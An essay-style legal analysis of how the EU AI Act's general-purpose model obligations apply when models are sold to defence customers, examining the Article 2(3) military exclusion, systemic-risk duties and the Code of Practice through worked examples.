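# Military-relevant capabilities under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

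## How the AI Act regulates general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it deals with finished products that use AI. A shorter part, Chapter V, deals with the large models inside those products, such as the language models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI train and sell. These developers' customers now include armed forces as well as banks and schools, but the Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The duties of a developer that has a defence ministry among its customers depend on how the Act defines a few terms.

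The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of the articles, with the changes marked.

### Models and systems

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. If one company trains a large language model and rents out access to it over the internet, and a second company uses it to build and sell a tool that sorts CVs for recruiters, the first company's product is a model and the second's is a system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The model is a component of the CV tool and possibly of thousands of other tools. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the law has to keep the two notions apart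 "to enable legal certainty".

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal or no risk, and lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk. These levels do not apply to general-purpose models, whose developers fall under Chapter V whether customers use the model to sort CVs or to write birthday cards. A company can be subject to both sets of rules. OpenAI, for example, trains its own models and built ChatGPT, which is a system, on them.

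Chapter V covers only general-purpose models. Under Article 3(63), such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. Because the definition contains no number, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. A model above the threshold probably qualifies if it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large amount of data.

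The compute threshold is only a starting point for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, as the European Commission's examples show. A model trained on a broad range of internet text using 10^24 FLOP likely counts as general-purpose. A model trained with the same amount of compute that can only transcribe speech does not, even though it produces text, because its task is narrow. Models that only play chess or only simulate the weather are also excluded. By the same reasoning, a model that only detects vehicles in aerial photographs would fall outside Chapter V, regardless of its training compute or military use. The difficult cases for defence are therefore broad models that can both draft a tender for office furniture and summarise intelligence reports.

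The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, and they state that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that departs from them does so at its own risk.

### Providers and the act of placing on the market

The duties in Chapter V fall on the provider. Article 3(3) defines the provider as whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. Article 2(1) also covers providers in third countries that place models on the Union market, and they must first appoint an authorised representative established in the EU. The definition includes a "public authority, agency or other body", so in principle a state body could be a provider.

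A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission counts downloads, cloud access, integration into an app and access through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model) as ways of supplying a model. According to the Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service.

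The obligations have one narrow exception. It applies when the provider uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties, the use does not affect the rights of natural persons, and the model is not classed as having systemic risk. Models with systemic risk are the most capable class and face stricter duties, and under *Recital 97* they "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital guides the interpretation of the articles and creates no duty by itself, but this one leaves little doubt about what the legislators wanted.

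Two limits on the trigger will matter for military cases. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's second trigger, "putting into service", means supplying something for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or for one's own use. Article 3(11) defines this trigger only for AI systems, so the rules for models apply only once a model is placed on the market.

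### Two tiers of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. It contains four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.)
- Give information to the firms that want to build the model into their own systems, so that they understand what it can and cannot do. This includes the tasks the provider intends the model for and its acceptable use policy.
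- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the reservations of copyright holders who do not want their works mined for data.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights, architecture and usage information public, need not prepare technical documentation for regulators, supply information to downstream providers or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

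Article 55 adds a second tier of obligations for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The broadest duty, in Article 55(1)(b), is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.

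The upper tier therefore depends on what counts as a systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of firms that build on a model and sell what they build. The definition covers public security, and it neither mentions nor excludes weapons. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident more concretely, as one that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of fundamental-rights law, or to serious harm to property or the environment.

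### How a model reaches the upper tier

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the mark for being general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

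A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, which can be well before training ends. If the provider fails to do so, the Commission may still designate the model when it finds out.

The provider can contest the classification in the same notification by arguing under Article 52(2) that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The most natural argument, which the Commission accepts in principle, is that the model falls short of the frontier. The compute threshold is fixed while the capability test moves with the best models available, so a model can exceed 10^25 FLOP and still be some way behind them. The burden of proof is on the provider. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and filing the argument does not suspend them.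 If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end when it informs the provider. A provider of a designated model can instead ask for reassessment, but no earlier than six months after the decision and only with objective, detailed and new reasons.

The presumption depends on compute alone. A provider would have trouble relying on Article 52(2) by arguing that its customers are trustworthy or include a government, because that provision concerns characteristics of the model.

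### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and phrases such as "assess and mitigate" leave much open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from many stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as adequate for showing compliance.

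The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. The Copyright chapter helps providers write the copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter sets out how the few companies with systemic-risk models should find, assess and reduce systemic risks. It names four risks that all its signatories must assess, and conventional weapons are not one of them.

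Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories to the Code at the start of August 2025. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not include Meta, which makes the Llama models, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

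Providers that have not signed the Code are still bound by the Act. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that does not follow the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission also expects it to report how it intends to comply. This applies to xAI for transparency and copyright. For the first year, the AI Office undertook to treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

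The Code gives its signatories no legal presumption of conformity, according to recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Once a European harmonised standard exists, a provider that complies with it will have that presumption for the duties the standard covers.

### The timetable, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives three dates:

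| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply. Models that reach the market after this date must comply. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines. |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply too. |

The provider of a model released in the autumn of 2025 had to comply with the Act from the model's release, although the Commission could not fine the provider until the following summer.

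Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change this timetable. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not amend the provision that starts the model duties (Article 113(b)) or the one that gives older models extra time (Article 111(3)). Its list of amendments goes straight from Article 50 to Article 56, so the wording of Articles 51 to 55 is also unchanged. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) likewise concludes that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the model obligations. As a result, the firm selling the CV tool in the example above has until December 2027 to meet its high-risk duties, while the company that trained the model can already be fined.

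The amendments changed the Code's legal position. Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision of its own, and give it general validity across the Union. The Commission no longer has that power. It now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking account of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Article 56(9) still allows it to lay down common rules itself if a code proves inadequate.

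### One model, two customers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to a Munich insurance company in March and to a member state's defence ministry in June. By March at the latest, the developer is a provider that has placed a systemic-risk model on the Union market, and both tiers of duty apply to it. In June the ministry builds the model into a planning tool that it uses only for military purposes. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) takes that tool out of the Act. The example raises the questions of whether the developer's duties for the model are reduced and whether its systemic-risk assessment must consider what the model could do in military hands.

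## What the military exclusion covers

The defence ministry's planning tool falls outside the AI Act because of Article 2(3), whose wording has not changed since 2024. The amending regulation published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026 rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2, on product safety and data protection, and added one on high-risk systems.

### The three subparagraphs

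Under the first subparagraph of the exclusion in *Article 2*, the Act stays out of fields that Union law does not govern, and it leaves the Member States' national security competences untouched "in any event". This holds whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work, so a government can hire a company for a national security task and keep its competence. The subparagraph mostly repeats the Treaties, and a software company could hardly use it to work out whether its own product has to comply.

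Companies have to rely on the second subparagraph, which excludes an AI system from the Act "where and in so far" as its supply, first deployment or later use serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and whatever type of entity is involved.

The third subparagraph covers systems that are kept outside the Union but whose output is used there. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) in third countries if the system's output is used in the Union. Without an exception, a company that analysed satellite images on servers in Virginia and sent the results to a member state's army would fall under the Act. The third subparagraph exempts such systems if their output is used in the Union exclusively for military, defence or national security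 purposes. If the army forwards the analysis to a civil agency planning flood relief, that condition is no longer met. Unlike the second subparagraph, the third does not contain the words "in so far", so on a literal reading one civilian use of the output would bring the whole system under the Act. It is hard to see why the legislators would have wanted that, and a court may well read the two subparagraphs alike.

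### "Exclusively" and "where and in so far"

"Exclusively" sets a strict test. If a company sells a system for nine military purposes and one civilian purpose, the sale is not exclusively military. "Where and in so far" ties the exclusion to a particular sale or use, so the Act can apply to a system when the police use it but not when the armed forces do. Applying the two phrases together means checking separately whether the sale, the first deployment and every later use each serve only an excluded purpose.

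The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025) explains the exclusion in paragraphs 22 to 28. These non-binding guidelines mainly concern the practices that Article 5 bans, but their account of Article 2(3) is relevant to any AI system. According to the Commission, the exclusion depends on the system's purposes or uses, not on who carries out the activity. If an intelligence agency hires a private operator to gather intelligence with live facial recognition, the operator's use is outside the Act. The same principle should also limit the exclusion for public bodies. A defence ministry that used CV-sorting software to hire civilian accountants would have trouble claiming a military purpose, although neither the Act nor the guidelines discuss such a case.

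*Recital 24* covers systems that have both excluded and non-excluded purposes, or that move from one to the other. If a provider places a system on the market for an excluded purpose and also for a civilian or law enforcement purpose, the system is in scope and the provider should make it comply. The guidelines call this a dual-use system and give the example of a company that offers facial recognition for both policing and national security. The buyer's military use of such a system remains outside the Act.

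A purely military system comes into scope if someone uses it for other purposes, even temporarily. The recital's examples are civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement and public security purposes. The entity using it for the new purpose is then responsible for ensuring compliance, unless the system already complies. The Commission adds that the entity has to verify compliance before the use begins. Conversely, the military use of a system sold for civilian purposes stays outside the Act.

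Under the guidelines, the Act also covers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. This fits the first subparagraph, which protects the competences of Member States and does not mention EU bodies.

### National security and the Court of Justice

The Act does not define the three excluded purposes. For national security, the Commission relies on *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice on national laws that required telecoms companies to retain their customers' data. The Court described national security as the interest in "protecting the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing acts that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, especially those that directly threaten the state or the population, such as terrorism. In later judgments, the Court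 held that national security does not include road safety or the administration of justice.

National security, which is excluded, is hard to separate from public security, which Recital 24 does not exclude. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines the two in much the same terms. For instance, one EU regulation includes threats to the functioning of institutions and risks to military interests under public security. The Court distinguishes national security threats by their nature, seriousness and specific circumstances, while public security also covers the general and permanent risk of disturbances. Vogiatzoglou objects that a developer cannot apply this distinction in advance, when it puts a product on the market.

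Article 5 of the Act allows the police to use live facial recognition in public places to prevent specific threats, including terrorist attacks, but only under strict conditions. Those conditions would be pointless if all work against terrorism counted as national security. A link to terrorism therefore cannot be enough to exempt a police system from the Act.

A government's own label is not enough to exclude a system either. In *Privacy International*, decided on the same day as *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court accepted that Member States define their essential security interests, but held that a national measure taken to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable" and does not release the state from complying with it. If a ministry invoked Article 2(3) for a system that in fact monitored traffic offences, a court could look at what the system was for.

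Vogiatzoglou goes further and argues that part of Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity, and held that EU law applies when a state imposes obligations on private firms in a field that EU law touches. The exclusion in Article 2(3), however, applies regardless of the type of entity. In 2021, Member States responded to the judgment by trying to get almost the same wording into a proposed ePrivacy Regulation. Vogiatzoglou says the case law "arguably" ranks above the Act. The argument may not succeed, because the Court was interpreting older telecoms privacy legislation that did not contain the phrase about types of entity. Until someone brings a case, companies and authorities have to work with the text as it stands.

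### Why the exclusion exists

Recital 24 justifies the exclusion for national security purposes by the operational needs of national security work, the national rules that already govern it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State. For military and defence purposes, it cites the same article and adds that the defence policies of the Member States and the Union are subject to public international law, which it calls the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

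The Act's legal basis also helps explain the exclusion. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, on the internal market, and used Article 16, on data protection, for some of the rules on policing. Neither article is a natural basis for rules on how armies fight. None of these reasons concerns risk. The legislators did not find that military AI is safe, and the exclusion is not evidence of how dangerous a given system is.

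The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, drew the opposite conclusion from the internal-market basis. In *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), which European Digital Rights, Access Now and other groups endorsed, ECNL argued that the Act sets minimum rules for products and does not regulate national security policy. On this view, requiring a system to be accurate and robust does not reduce a state's responsibility for its security, while exempting some buyers splits the market that the Act is supposed to unify. The argument is reasonable for products that companies sell widely, but weaker for the duties on deployers, which would have affected how an intelligence service works.

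### How the wording changed during the negotiations

The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a recital narrowed this to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. The proposal's Article 2(3) did not mention national security. That November, Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The compromise added national security to the exclusion and cited Article 4(2). It also replaced the reference to foreign and security policy with the reasoning about international law, and stated that a military system used for other purposes would fall within the Act.

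Futurium's *Council of EU* summary reports that, by the end of 2022, the Council's negotiating position also excluded defence purposes. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions to the wishes of several Member States. The final wording came late in the negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The French-language *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) concludes that the Act clearly followed the Council. It defends this result, arguing that autonomous weapons need international rules, but expects the Act to have some effect on defence.

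The changes settled one of the doubts ECNL had raised about the drafts. The phrase "developed or used" left it unclear whether the exclusion covered a military system that a firm built without a government contract. The final text does cover such a system, because placing it on the market exclusively for military purposes is enough.

The Treaty on European Union refers to military "assets", "means" and "capabilities" but does not define military purposes. ECNL also asked whether an army has a military purpose when it uses facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission. Recital 24 now lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a system under the Act, but the status of peacekeeping is still unsettled. A defence ministry would have a good argument that peacekeeping counts as a defence purpose, because the Treaty makes it one of the tasks of the common security and defence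 policy.

### Four systems

Suppose a company builds software that proposes targets to artillery officers and sells it only to armies. The sale, deployment and use are all exclusively military, so the software is outside the Act. But if the company also starts to market it to border police, the company becomes the provider of a dual-use system and has to make it comply with the Act. If an army lends the software to a charity that wants to locate minefields, the charity becomes responsible for making it comply.

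A translation tool that its maker sells to armies and hospitals is a dual-use system from the start, so the maker has to comply with the Act however large its military sales. The requirements for a plain translation tool may be few, since the Act leaves systems of minimal risk unregulated. An army has no duties under the Act when it uses the tool to translate intercepted messages. The maker could also produce a separate version for armies alone, and the sale of that version would be exclusively military. Vogiatzoglou expects that firms serving both markets will in effect have to develop two types of system, one compliant and one not.

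In the third case, an army lends a city's police drones that follow people on the ground and recognise their faces in live video, for use at a football final. The loan lasts only a weekend, but the Act still applies because Recital 24 covers temporary use. The purpose is now law enforcement, so the ban on live facial recognition in public places applies unless the police can rely on one of its exceptions. The same would be true if soldiers flew the drones at the request of the police, because the Act defines law enforcement to include activities carried out on behalf of the police. The Act stops applying when the drones go back to the army and to military work.

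The police must also verify that the system complies, although its manufacturer never had to prepare the documentation that would show this. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a provider, and this could apply to the police. The original provider must then give the new one technical documentation and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A manufacturer whose own sale was outside the Act could also argue that it was never a provider under the Act. In either case, the police might be legally responsible for a system that they cannot examine.

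In the last case, an officer asks an ordinary subscription chatbot to plan the route of a supply convoy. The planning is outside the Act, and the officer's unit has no duties as a deployer for it, but the company that offered the chatbot to the public keeps its duties for the system. The last sentence of Recital 24 puts a civilian system used for military purposes outside the Act. Read alone, it might suggest that the whole chatbot is excluded, but the words "in so far" limit the exclusion to the military use. Whether the exclusion also covers the model behind the chatbot is a separate question, because the second subparagraph refers only to AI systems.

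### Military systems in civilian hands

Critics of the exclusion worry about cases like the drone. Several spoke to the journalist Raluca Besliu for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026). Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University said that the line between civilian and military AI is increasingly blurred and that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. That is true of the articles, which do not use the term, but Recital 24 deals with such systems.

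The more serious objection, made by Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights, is that assessing a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data, trained the models and chose their assumptions. Military developers may have used classified or biased data, or data that people never agreed to share. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubted that systems built under such conditions would later meet EU standards. Ajanovic also pointed to a long pattern of surveillance tools built to find terrorists being used to monitor street activism. ECNL had made a similar point about Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that was nominally for national security but was allegedly also used for law enforcement, with human rights violations in many countries.

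Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed the claim that military AI develops without governance. Gambula noted that defence systems must meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory", and that states can adopt common European reference points, such as the European Defence Standards Reference System. Slijper was not convinced, arguing that military systems keep changing and would need continuous monitoring to stay in line with civilian requirements.

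Gambula is probably right that armies test what they buy. But an army tests whether a system works for the army, so a police force can learn little from the resulting certificate about how the system treats passers-by at a football match. Outsiders also have trouble checking how demanding the controls are, or whether unpublished ones exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparative study, left defence out of its survey partly because states often govern military AI through unpublished instruments.

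It is also unclear how often military systems cross over into civilian use in Europe. Besliu examined two projects with money from the European Defence Fund: FaRADAI (€18 million), on adaptive AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN (€13.5 million), on automated handling of cyber incidents in military networks. Companies in both also develop dual-use AI. One of them, HENSOLDT, makes computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft, but it told Besliu that neither the computers nor the sensors had gone into civilian use. Besliu documents no crossover from either project, but EU institutions might not notice one, because none has the authority to track these systems after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson described the fund as a research and development instrument that "does not go further than that".

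Ajanovic wants safeguards to apply directly to military and national security AI, so that less depends on the moment of transfer. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) says the EU is unlikely to add purely military AI to the Act later, and proposes a separate European framework that would borrow the Act's risk levels. Because of Article 4(2), such a framework would depend on the Member States' agreement.

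In December 2024, Vogiatzoglou suspected that the exclusion would matter less in practice than the debate over it suggested, because building systems solely for national security to avoid the Act might not be profitable. In January 2026, the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, described Europe as "radically increasing defense investments". Higher government spending makes it easier for a company to rely on military customers alone.

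## Whether the exclusion reaches models as well as systems

Suppose again that a developer sells access to the same model to a Munich insurance company in March and to a defence ministry in June. The ministry's planning tool is outside the AI Act, but no article states in so many words what the sale to the ministry does to the developer's duties for the model. The best reading is that they continue almost unchanged. The argument has four steps:

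1. The sentences in Article 2(3) that exclude military products refer to AI systems, and a general-purpose model is not an AI system.
2. Elsewhere in Article 2, the legislators excluded "AI systems or AI models" together, so they knew how to exclude models when they wanted to.
3. A provider takes on the duties in Chapter V by placing a model on the market, whatever each customer then does with it.
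4. A model that civilians can also buy does not serve exclusively military purposes, so its provider would keep its duties even if the exclusion covered models.

### The wording of Article 2

The paragraphs of *Article 2* do not all name the same things:

| Paragraph | Subject | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1)(a) | Providers who must comply | AI systems and general-purpose AI models |
| 2(3), second and third subparagraphs | Military, defence and national security purposes | AI systems |
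| 2(6) | Products made and used only for scientific research | AI systems or AI models |
| 2(8) | Research, testing and development before release | AI systems or AI models |
| 2(12) | Free and open-source releases | AI systems |

According to Recital 97, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". On this reading, Article 2(3) excludes the ministry's planning tool but does not mention the model inside it.

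The open-source exclusion in Article 2(12) is good evidence that "AI systems" in Article 2 does not include models. If it did, most open-source models would be outside the Act altogether, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which exempt the providers of such models from only some of their duties, would make no sense. The legislators therefore wrote separate open-source rules for systems and models, but a military exclusion only for systems. A court would need a good reason to give "AI systems" a wider meaning in the military exclusion.

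One possible reason is that the drafters forgot about models. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, a guide by computer scientists and lawyers, recount that the Act originally dealt with AI for a limited number of purposes, such as recruitment. The EU added general-purpose AI after large language models arrived in late 2022. Ho-Dac (2024) writes in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* that negotiators added the category of general-purpose models at the end of the negotiations. By then, the Council had written much of the military exclusion.

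The drafting was not always careful either. Article 3(63) leaves models used for research before their release out of the definition of a general-purpose model, although Article 2(8) already excludes such research from the Act. Hermanns and colleagues say only that this happened "for some reason". The absence of the word "models" from the military exclusion could also be a drafting mistake.

The history of the research exclusions, however, makes it less likely that the military exclusion omits models by oversight. In the Council's negotiating position of December 2022, the two research exclusions covered only AI systems. The final text adds models to both, so the negotiators revised the list of exclusions after the model category was introduced. They were also still working on the military exclusion at that late stage, and they did not add models to it. This does not prove that they left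 models out on purpose.

Even if a provider could prove that legislators left models out of the exclusion by mistake, this might not help it, because a court would have to extend the exclusion beyond its wording. Vogiatzoglou notes in Verfassungsblog that the Court of Justice has long interpreted security exceptions to EU law strictly. The current wording is also workable, because it exempts the ministry's tool while still regulating the company that sells the model.

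### Placing on the market and later use

Whether the military exclusion covers a system depends on its sale, first deployment and later use. The duties for a general-purpose model arise only from placing it on the market.

Customers have no duties under Chapter V. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that the model rules regulate only the provider. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the market is not a provider and does not have to check whether the model complies. The same must be true of a ministry that uses such a model, so it does not need an exclusion to protect it from Chapter V.

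The European Commission came closest to saying whether the exclusion covers models in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, in a version that predates the final Code. There it contrasts the rules for systems, which depend on the context of use, with the rules for models, which apply "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use". It adds that a provider building its own model into its own system must comply with the model obligations and, "if the AI system falls within the scope of the AI Act", with the requirements for systems. Because that condition applies only to the system requirements, the maker of a purely military system, which is outside the scope, would on this account still have to meet the obligations for its model. But the Commission did not mention defence in this passage, and its answers do not bind the courts.

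Suppose the developer builds the planning tool itself and delivers it to the ministry as a finished product. Recital 97 suggests that the Act still regulates the model inside the tool. Under the recital, when a provider supplies its own model inside its own system, the model obligations apply "in addition to those for AI systems". A defence supplier might object that the exclusion should cover the model too, because the ministry never receives it separately and it seems odd to regulate one part of an excluded tool. The supplier can also argue that the recital's wording assumes a system with obligations of its own, and a military tool has none. The articles do not rule out this argument.

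The objection does not help the developer in the example. Only the first supply counts as placing on the market, and that was the sale to the insurer in March. The developer cannot undo this by supplying the same model to a ministry in June, whether separately or inside a tool. The objection matters only for models supplied exclusively to defence customers.

A similar question arises when the model comes from abroad. Suppose a developer supplies a model to an American contractor, which builds it into a command system and delivers the system to a European army. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on model obligations treat a model supplied outside the Union as placed on the Union market once a customer places a system containing it on that market or puts the system into service there. If the developer has clearly excluded the Union market, the customer becomes the model's provider instead.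 The Commission says it wants "all general-purpose AI models used in the Union" to comply. Taken literally, this includes the model in the army's command system, but the guidelines do not discuss the military exclusion, so the Commission may not have been thinking of armies.

### A model with civilian customers

Even if a court held that "AI systems" in Article 2(3) includes models, the developer would still have to show that its model served exclusively military purposes, but it also supplies the model to the insurance company. The exclusion applies only "where and in so far" as the purpose is military, so it could cover at most the supply to the ministry.

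This would change very little, because the developer owes its duties for the model as a whole. It prepares one set of technical documentation, has one copyright policy and publishes one summary of its training data. It would have to do all of this because of the insurer, even if the ministry had never bought access.

The duty to inform firms that build on the model, by contrast, depends on who those firms are. If a contractor builds the planning tool for the ministry, the developer might not have to inform it under the Act. Article 53(1)(b) covers all providers of AI systems who intend to integrate the model, but it is partly meant to help those firms meet their own obligations, and the contractor has none for a purely military tool. The European Commission likewise says that model providers must cooperate with such firms if the firms' systems are within the scope of the Act. The contractor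 might have to secure the information in its contract, though a developer that has already prepared the documents for other customers would have little reason to refuse.

### National security and the Treaties

The opening sentence of Article 2(3) protects the Member States' national security competences. It does not mention systems, and it limits the whole Act, including the model duties in Chapter V. A provider that wants to avoid those duties has a better argument under this sentence than under the sentences about systems.

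But the sentence protects the powers of states, and most of the model duties do not affect those powers. A ministry can buy a model and decide how to use it even if the developer has not published a summary of the training data. A conflict is more likely over enforcement. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market. If it ordered the recall of a model that an army relied on for planning, the government could plausibly argue that the recall affected its national security competence. The simplest solution would be to exempt the army's copy from the recall. The developer would still have to document the model and assess its risks.

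A government could also rely directly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, but the Court of Justice has not treated that article as removing armed forces from EU law altogether. In *B. K. v Republika Slovenija* (2021), a case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty, it held that EU working-time rules can apply to some military activities but not to others, such as actual operations. *La Quadrature du Net* left only purely governmental activities under the national security exception, and a company that sells a model to insurers and ministries is not carrying out such an activity.

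Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a Member State take measures it considers necessary to protect essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. Those measures must not harm competition in products that are not intended for specifically military purposes, such as a model sold to insurance companies. The article gives rights to states, so the developer could not rely on it without a government measure.

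Recital 24 raises one more objection. It says that the possibility of a system falling within the Act should not affect whether defence bodies can use it for military purposes. If the developer trains its model to refuse questions about explosives to reduce systemic risk, the ministry's tool becomes less useful, and the ministry could argue that the Act has affected its use. But the sentence concerns dual-use systems, whose makers must comply with the Act in full. The legislators evidently thought that an army could be free to use a product whose maker had legal duties. The recital keeps the Act from regulating the army's use, but it does not entitle the army to a product without safeguards, and a recital cannot create an exemption.

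### Risks that arise only in military use

The hardest question is whether providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that arise only in military use. Article 55(1)(b) requires them to assess and mitigate risks that stem from a model's use, and it does not limit "use" to civilian use. Suppose the ministry's tool proposes targets, and a flaw in the model makes it mistake field hospitals for command posts. The insurance company will never encounter this problem, but the developer may still have to assess it.

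There is a reasonable argument against requiring the developer to study how the ministry's tool might fail and change the model accordingly. The AI Act does not apply to the tool, and such a requirement would regulate it indirectly, through its supplier. The legislators also wanted to leave the use of lethal force to international law.

On the other hand, Article 2(3) excludes systems from the Act, but that does not in itself exclude their effects from an assessment of the model. The European Commission states through its Service Desk that the Act regulates general-purpose models placed on the Union market, "including their development and use".

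Ignoring every excluded use would also let the developer leave serious dangers out of its assessment. Article 2(3) does not distinguish between the armies of Member States and other armies, so a hostile army that used the model to plan an attack on Europe's power grid would be using it exclusively for military purposes. So would a foreign state that used it to develop a chemical weapon for its armed forces. The European Commission gives the lowering of barriers to chemical or biological weapons development as an example of a systemic risk. The legislators can hardly have wanted developers to disregard that risk whenever the weapon was being built for an army.

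The remaining case is use by a friendly ministry, and the definition of systemic risk excludes many of the risks from that use. A flaw that leads an army to strike the wrong buildings on a distant battlefield could be a catastrophe for the people there, but it would not normally have the significant impact on the Union market that the definition requires. Other risks meet the definition regardless of the ministry's use. If the model is good at finding weaknesses in power grids, criminals might exploit that ability too, so the developer has to assess it.

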